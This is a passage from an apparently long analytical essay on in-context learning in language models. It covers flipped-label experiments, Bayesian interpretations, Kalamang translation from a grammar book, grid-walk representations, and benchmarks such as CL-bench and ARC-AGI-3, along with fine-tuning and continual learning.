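| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 9.5% | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
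| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.6% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.2% | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 15.8% | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2% | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.1% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.9% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.4% | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

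All eight models gave more flipped answers with eight examples than with four, so their answers can shift. Eight examples didn't produce a reliable exchange, and the study didn't test whether twenty or a hundred would. The untuned Llama model flipped more often than its tuned version, in line with what Wei and colleagues found for PaLM. Two models that did poorly without examples gave fewer flipped answers after the first flipped example, probably because even a mislabelled example showed them the format.

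The prompt also conflicted with the examples, because it kept the usual instruction to classify the sentiment of the review. A model that labelled a good review "POS" was therefore following the instruction. This makes the result hard to compare with tests that give only examples.

Tasks with more than two labels show that a model can partly stop using its default labels without learning the rule that replaces them, which a two-label task hides. In a news-topic task, the examples moved each label one place along a cycle of four. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the original label 44 per cent of the time and the rotated one 21 per cent. The other 35 per cent of its answers matched neither, compared with 14 per cent wrong answers after eight normal examples.

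### Hundreds of examples, other architectures and new weights

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used far more than eight examples. Later papers summarise its result differently. Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples, while *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both could be right if the outcome depends on the model.

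Bigelow and colleagues took their flipped-label task from that paper. The task is to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the labels permuted. In their experiments, models needed many more examples to learn the permuted labels than to adopt a persona, although a persona such as a narcissist also contradicts what post-training had encouraged.

Networks other than transformers also respond to flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared seven models of about a billion parameters: three transformers, two state-space models (which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory), and two hybrids. They scored answers against the flipped labels, and all seven models did better with flipped examples than with none.

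That is a low bar, though. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time on a two-label task scores 20 per cent against flipped labels before it sees any examples. If the examples only made it guess at random, its score would rise by 30 points. This may be why two of the models gained from flipped examples but almost nothing from correct ones.

Changing the weights helps much more clearly. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tests this on Navigate, a task in which a model reads a list of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. When the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No", in-context learning alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did significantly better, especially when the training prompts contained examples. The network could therefore represent the swapped answers, so in-context learning must have done badly for some other reason.

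### The same label every time

Liu tested another misleading context, in which all the examples have the same label. In the main task, a model sees eight short descriptions labelled "cat" and then one of a dog. Six untuned models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the examples had balanced labels. The largest, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86 per cent with balanced labels to zero when all eight were "cat". With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", it was right 42 per cent of the time.

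As Liu acknowledges, a Bayesian might do the same, because the examples also fit a rule that always gives the answer "cat". How strongly the examples support that rule depends on the descriptions. If some describe dogs, each of those is strong evidence against the ordinary rule. If all eight describe cats, the labels fit both rules, and the only evidence for the constant rule is the coincidence that no dog came up. If cats and dogs are equally common, the probability of that is 1 in 256, which contributes 8 bits of evidence.

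Liu considers a second experiment inconsistent with Bayesian accounts. The eight labels were nonsense, drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Liu argues that varied nonsense fits no coherent concept, so on a Bayesian account the labels should be uninformative and the models should return to the sensible answer. Instead, four models gave these five words a combined probability of 42 to 67 per cent and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

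But varied nonsense labels are very informative. A rule that draws each label from those five words gives each one a probability of 1/5, while a learner's fallback that labels are random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each one 1/50,000. The difference is 13.3 bits per example, or 106 bits for eight. Specifying which five words the rule uses takes at most 78 bits, which leaves at least 28 bits in its favour. The rule that labels dogs "dog" fits the examples even worse than the random-token fallback unless it allows for constant, bizarre errors. A Bayesian who had ever met tasks with arbitrary labels would expect the next label to be another nonsense word.

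Liu also found that a readout of the middle layers in Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct animal almost every time, but the upper layers then replaced it with the repeated label. Liu argues that no Bayesian posterior computes the right answer and then discards it. This objection applies only to a claim about the network's internal steps. A network that averages the predictions of several rules may first have to compute each prediction, and the ordinary rule predicts "dog".

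The effect of position is better evidence against simple Bayesian updating. One correct example at the end of the list raised accuracy from zero to 100 per cent, but the same example at the beginning had no effect. A learner that treats examples as independent given the rule would respond the same way wherever the example appeared.

### Three readings of slow flipping

A model may be slow to follow flipped labels because the flipped rule has a small prior, because the model gives the examples too little weight, or because other hypotheses gain some of the probability that the default rule loses. The table compares three learners that all give the flipped rule a prior of one in a million. The first considers only the default rule and the flipped rule. The second does the same but gives each example half its proper weight. The third updates correctly but also considers the hypothesis that the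 labels are noise, with a prior of 1 per cent. The figures are the probability each learner gives to the flipped label for the next review after a run of consistently flipped examples.

| Flipped examples | Small prior | Half-weight evidence | Noise as a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 11% | 10% | 45% |
| 8 | 88% | 11% | 50% |
| 12 | 90% | 38% | 54% |
| 16 | 90% | 88% | 72% |
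| 24 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Discounting delays the sudden switch that a small prior produces and makes it more gradual. Competition from noise makes the model lose confidence early and then stay near 50 per cent for a long time. The examples are strong evidence against the default, but each one favours the flipped rule over noise by only 0.85 bits, so the flipped rule needs 16 examples to overtake noise.

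Several of the results resemble the third pattern. The GPT-3 models fell to guessing and stayed there, and the Llama model on news topics spread its answers across labels that neither rule supported. But noise can't fully explain the GPT-3 results. A learner that updated correctly would have to consider the flipped rule about 150 million times less probable than noise at the start to remain near guessing after 32 consistently flipped examples.

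Discounting fits the preference for recent examples, but a uniform discount would slow the learning of every mapping equally, so it doesn't explain why the models learned "A" and "B" faster than flipped labels, or why instruction tuning helped with "foo" and "bar" but hurt with flipped labels. Those differences suggest a low prior for the flipped rule. The causes probably act together. Average accuracy is a poor way to separate them because it can hide sudden switches within individual prompts.

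### What one sentence of instruction changes

An instruction such as "the labels below are exchanged" is also evidence, and the learner gets it before the first example. Suppose it raises the odds of the flipped rule a thousandfold, or by about 10 bits. The flipped rule then leads after 4 examples instead of 7 for the learner with only a small prior, after 7 instead of 13 for the one that discounts evidence, and after 4 instead of 16 for the one that suspects noise. The instruction helps the last learner most because it explains why the labels look wrong.

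In all three cases the benefit should disappear once there are enough examples, since every learner in the table ends at 90 per cent with or without the sentence. When Kossen and colleagues tried such instructions, telling the models about the flip helped at first and stopped helping as examples accumulated, as predicted, but the predictions never became as certain as with normal labels. If a low prior had caused the remaining gap, enough examples would have closed it. Fading evidence or a model that carries out the exchange unreliably could leave such a gap.

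The test may understate what an instruction can do, because most of those models had no training in following instructions. Gupta and colleagues' untuned models also made little use of a sentence describing a coin. The models also could not reason in writing before answering, for example by noting that the labels seemed to be swapped and then applying that rule, because Kossen and colleagues read the label probabilities directly and Krishna Kumar allowed at most three tokens of output.

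The same arithmetic applies to an instruction that conflicts with the examples. If the request to classify sentiment in Krishna Kumar's prompts gave 10 bits of evidence against the flipped rule, a learner with a one-in-a-million prior would need 10 flipped examples instead of 7, two more than the study provided.

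## New rules, languages and concepts supplied in the context

A model translating into a language absent from its training has to get the words, their endings and the rules for combining them from the context, whereas a model following flipped labels only has to swap two words it already knows.

### A language from one grammar book

In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues put a grammar of Kalamang, about 500 pages long, into the context and asked models to translate between Kalamang and English. The language was documented only recently, and the models had not seen it in training. The models reached a basic competence, which suggested that they could learn a language by reading a description of it.

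But the grammar also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations, and the models might have learned mainly from those. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book into its explanations and its translated examples. The table gives their CHRF++ scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 test sentences. CHRF++ runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

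| Material in the context | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations added little to the examples. They raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, or by 0.7 compared with the glossed examples, and lowered the score for translation into English by 0.3. Explanations alone worked better than no material at all, but a bare word list one-ninth as long did better in both directions.

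Aycock and colleagues could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test vocabulary it contained. The scores are therefore no evidence that the model used the explanations for translation, though they don't prove that it ignored them. Tests on Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen a little of in training, gave similar results.

Grammar helped slightly on other tasks when presented compactly. The researchers replaced the book's explanations with a list of standard features, such as word order and noun cases, and kept the translated examples. With this prompt, Gemini was up to 8 percentage points better at telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one than it was with the whole book. It also labelled 46 per cent of word parts correctly, compared with 40 per cent with the whole book and 21 per cent with the explanations alone. However, a simple classifier based on frequency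 got 44 per cent.

Kalamang is also less remote from the training data than it may seem. In one of the book's sentences, about a dog eating a fish, an ending marks the word for fish as the object, much as endings do in Latin. Training data in many languages contains most such grammatical devices, though not this combination of them.

A rough calculation suggests why vocabulary mattered so much. Linguists have recorded nearly 100 standard features of Kalamang. If each had two equally likely values, specifying all of them would take about 100 bits. Matching 3,000 unfamiliar words to 3,000 familiar meanings takes log₂(3,000!), or about 30,000 bits. A full grammar contains far more than 100 features, but most of the information the model lacks is probably still vocabulary. The prior probability of the correct dictionary is therefore about one in 2^30,000. The dictionary is still not hard to learn,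 because each line of a word list supplies the missing information for its own entry.

### Structures that a model forms but does not use

A familiar word can also take on a new meaning from its place in the context. Park and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid. They took a random walk across the grid, moving from each square to a neighbouring one, and gave language models only the resulting list of words. As the list grew, the models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid, so that words on neighbouring squares had similar representations.

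Training can't have contained this arrangement, since there are about 2 × 10^13 ways to place 16 words on a 4-by-4 grid. The model has learned something new in context, at least in the sense that researchers can read it from its activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) replicated the result and tested whether models could use what they had encoded, studying four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on grids and lines of words.

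When the walk was in the models' own unfinished answer, they could reliably continue it with a word from a neighbouring square. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and the answer began a few tokens later. The models' internal map was about equally good in both cases, and longer walks didn't help.

In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with about ten pairs of words that shared a rule, such as the second word being two squares below the first. The model then had to complete a new pair. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time, both for this rule and for a rule of one square down. For the one-square rule, a random neighbour would be right 33 per cent of the time.

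The models could learn the rule. When the researchers replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, and some models passed 75 per cent. Lepori and colleagues also found that the models' representations of the words encoded the map less accurately once those words appeared in the example pairs. They conclude that representations learned in context are largely inert, meaning that a researcher can detect them but the model can't use them.

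This failure is hard to attribute to either an improbable or a missing hypothesis, because the models encoded the grid and could follow the rule when they had the coordinates, but rarely combined the two. Continuing a walk is also an easier test than it looks, because a model only needs a record of which words have appeared next to each other. To find the square below, it has to work out which of up to four neighbours lies in that direction.

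### Rules and facts written by experts

Tests closer to ordinary use give the model a long document and ask it to work with the contents. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 such documents, averaging about 10,000 tokens, with 1,899 tasks. The documents include the laws of a fictional country, invented games, altered scientific definitions and manuals for obscure products. A model without the documents solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks, so recalling facts from training was almost no help.

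With the context, ten leading models of the time solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 was best at 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both.

Strict marking makes these scores look worse than they are. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass a task with 17 criteria only 17 per cent of the time.

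The choice of judge also makes a large difference, so scores from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 aren't comparable. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4, and five models scored between 1.7 and 6.6 per cent without any special method, while GPT-5.4 itself scored 3.7 per cent. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's low score mainly to formatting errors and suggests that GPT-5.4 may also be an unusually strict judge.

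Most tasks in CL-bench also require little inference about hidden rules. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), 71.6 per cent of the requirements used for marking are stated explicitly in the task or context. Fewer than 3 per cent depend on an implicit example or a repeated pattern. Dou and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery from a software manual. It correctly refused to call a function that the manual didn't contain, but it left out the required request for airspace clearance, which was in the manual. The failure therefore didn't involve an improbable hypothesis.

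The material in CL-bench is new mainly in its details. A fictional country still has courts, precedents and statutes, and an invented game has players and moves. The benchmark is therefore a much weaker test than the textbook thought experiment, in which a whole field of concepts was missing from training. But these models had trouble even with new combinations of familiar concepts.

Working through a context before answering helps somewhat. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), extracting skills specific to each context and adding them to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 11.1 to 16.5 per cent. Some of the largest gains were on tasks that involved finding patterns in data.

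### What written reasoning changes

A model can reach a combination in steps by writing down a rule, testing it and revising it, even if a single forward pass gave that combination almost no probability. But the same trained network generates the proposals, so the model is still unlikely to propose a rule that has low probability under its prior.

If each proposal has a probability q of being the true rule, finding it takes 1/q proposals on average. This number rises much faster than the number of examples needed to make up for a low prior, which grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. The table compares the two, assuming 200 tokens to write and check each proposal and the sharp examples used earlier (0.95 against 0.05).

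| Probability of the true rule | Correctly labelled examples needed | Average proposals needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 200 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000, in two parts that can be checked separately | 5 | 2,000 | 400,000 |

In the last row, each part has a probability of one in a thousand, and the model can check each one separately. The test in which Llama-3-8B had to produce French translations spelled backwards has the same structure. Reversing one of the example answers would produce a French word, which would make the rest of the rule obvious. But if a code stays unreadable until every part of the key is right, the model would have to search all million combinations.

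The table assumes that the examples don't influence the proposals, but in practice a model reads the examples first. If it then proposed rules with exactly their posterior probabilities, the true rule would come up about half the time once the examples had offset its low prior probability, and a long search would be unnecessary. Search is most useful when a model gives the examples too little weight in its immediate predictions but can properly check a rule it has written down.

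A language model that reasons in words could in principle write down any rule that can be described in words, because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability (unless its developers cut off the least likely tokens). A description of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, would appear about once in a million attempts. A rule that the model can describe and carry out step by step therefore no longer has a probability of exactly zero, but finding it may still take too many attempts to be practical.

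### Finding a rule and applying it

Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning brought models close to exact Bayesian updating when the prompt listed the hypotheses. Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models, but on tasks where the models had to find the structure themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 had to infer the layout from 1,500 words or word pairs. Many of them did markedly better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

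The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes on the same rules when the prompt gave them the coordinates. When asked only to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the scoring didn't check whether they had placed the words correctly. So the main difficulty was recovering a usable map rather than applying a rule to it. Removing the written reasoning consistently made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better.

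CL-bench has a similar gap. Models solved about 11 or 12 per cent of the tasks that required finding laws in data or working within a simulated environment, roughly 6 percentage points fewer than in the other categories. The data-based contexts are also the longest on average, which may explain part of the gap. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's overall score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. In CLBench-V, a related benchmark with images, different models were best at learning new information and at applying it.

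*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, scores a model's explanations separately from its numerical predictions. GPT-5.5's prediction error was a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but its explanations scored about the same (0.59 and 0.61, respectively) and it passed fewer problems. A good fit to the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found the right law.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 50 per cent in at least one of five attempts. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed 78 per cent with five attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 are 21.7, 36.4 and 71 per cent. Extra attempts helped on some problems, but on others the models apparently kept making unsuccessful proposals. This would be expected if the models were very unlikely to produce the right idea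 on the hardest problems, although five attempts are too few to show that they could not produce it.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to try actions to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

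Scores then rose quickly. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 per cent for that model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the foundation uses the Standard one to compare models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

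The rise could come from better search at test time or from training that brought games of this kind closer to the models' prior. Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points, and further training can't explain that gap because the model was the same and only the harness differed. The scores are therefore good evidence that the handling of context during play matters. But comparing two harnesses on one model doesn't explain why Astra did so much better than the best model in March.

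Astra has different weights from the March model, so training probably accounts for much of that improvement. OpenAI credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment for the model as a whole, so it is unclear what changed for these games. Training on many similar games could have made their rules more familiar. It could also have taught the model a general way of exploring, much as training on enough varied linear functions taught Raventós and colleagues' transformers a method that worked on new ones. In that case the two explanations overlap, because training would have improved the model's search by making good search strategies more probable.

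Running the March model with a newer harness and a larger budget would show how much search alone can do. Games with a type of rule not used in any training environment would test the other explanation. Keeping the scored games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train on similar games.

Whatever the mixture, the results are evidence that a model with frozen weights can work out unfamiliar rules over a long interaction. They are weaker evidence that it can learn radically new concepts, because a game with new rules can still be built from familiar concepts such as objects, movement and goals.

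### Moving the context into the weights

If a model uses material in its context poorly, developers can try to put the material into its weights. Doc-to-LoRA, a method from 2026, does this by turning a document into a small set of added weights.

Aycock and colleagues' experiments with Kalamang allow a rough comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They put the book's translated sentences in Llama 3.1 8B's context, trained the model on them, or did both.

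| Llama 3.1 8B | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| Glossed sentences in the context | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Training on the sentences | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| Both | 28.8 | 33.1 |

Training and context together did much better than either alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the first two rows use the instruction-tuned version of the model and the training sentences had no glosses. The benefit of training depended on the model. A small specialised translation model trained on the sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its context, but it did worse than Gemini when translating into English. Gemini did worse when trained on the sentences than when given them in context.

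Changing a model's weights can also damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In-context learning might reduce this damage. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan hypothesizes that weight updates can be more targeted when the model has correctly inferred the current task from its context.

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such updates are unnecessary for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write short notes to keep permanently in its context, along with longer documentation that it could look up. In the essay's example, a model reserves half of its million-token context window for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then a new model may be available, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

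The author made up these figures to show how much room there is, and hasn't tested the training that would teach models to write better notes. The author also distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and expects gains in intelligence to come only with new models. The argument is convincing for facts, such as a company's preferred language, but less so for concepts that take practice to use, since the models in Lepori and colleagues' study couldn't use a map they had already formed. Better models may overcome this, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests some already have to a degree.

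So far, elaborate systems have no clear advantage over keeping past work in the context. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranked first of the 12 systems on the leaderboard, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model running inside Claude Code, a coding agent, scored 0.185. The difference is small, and both rewards are low.

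Models can also learn notes through training, though this takes longer. One reader of the essay recommends publishing documentation where developers collect training text, so that later models will already know it. This is similar to the loop of in-context learning and retraining proposed in the 2026 debate.
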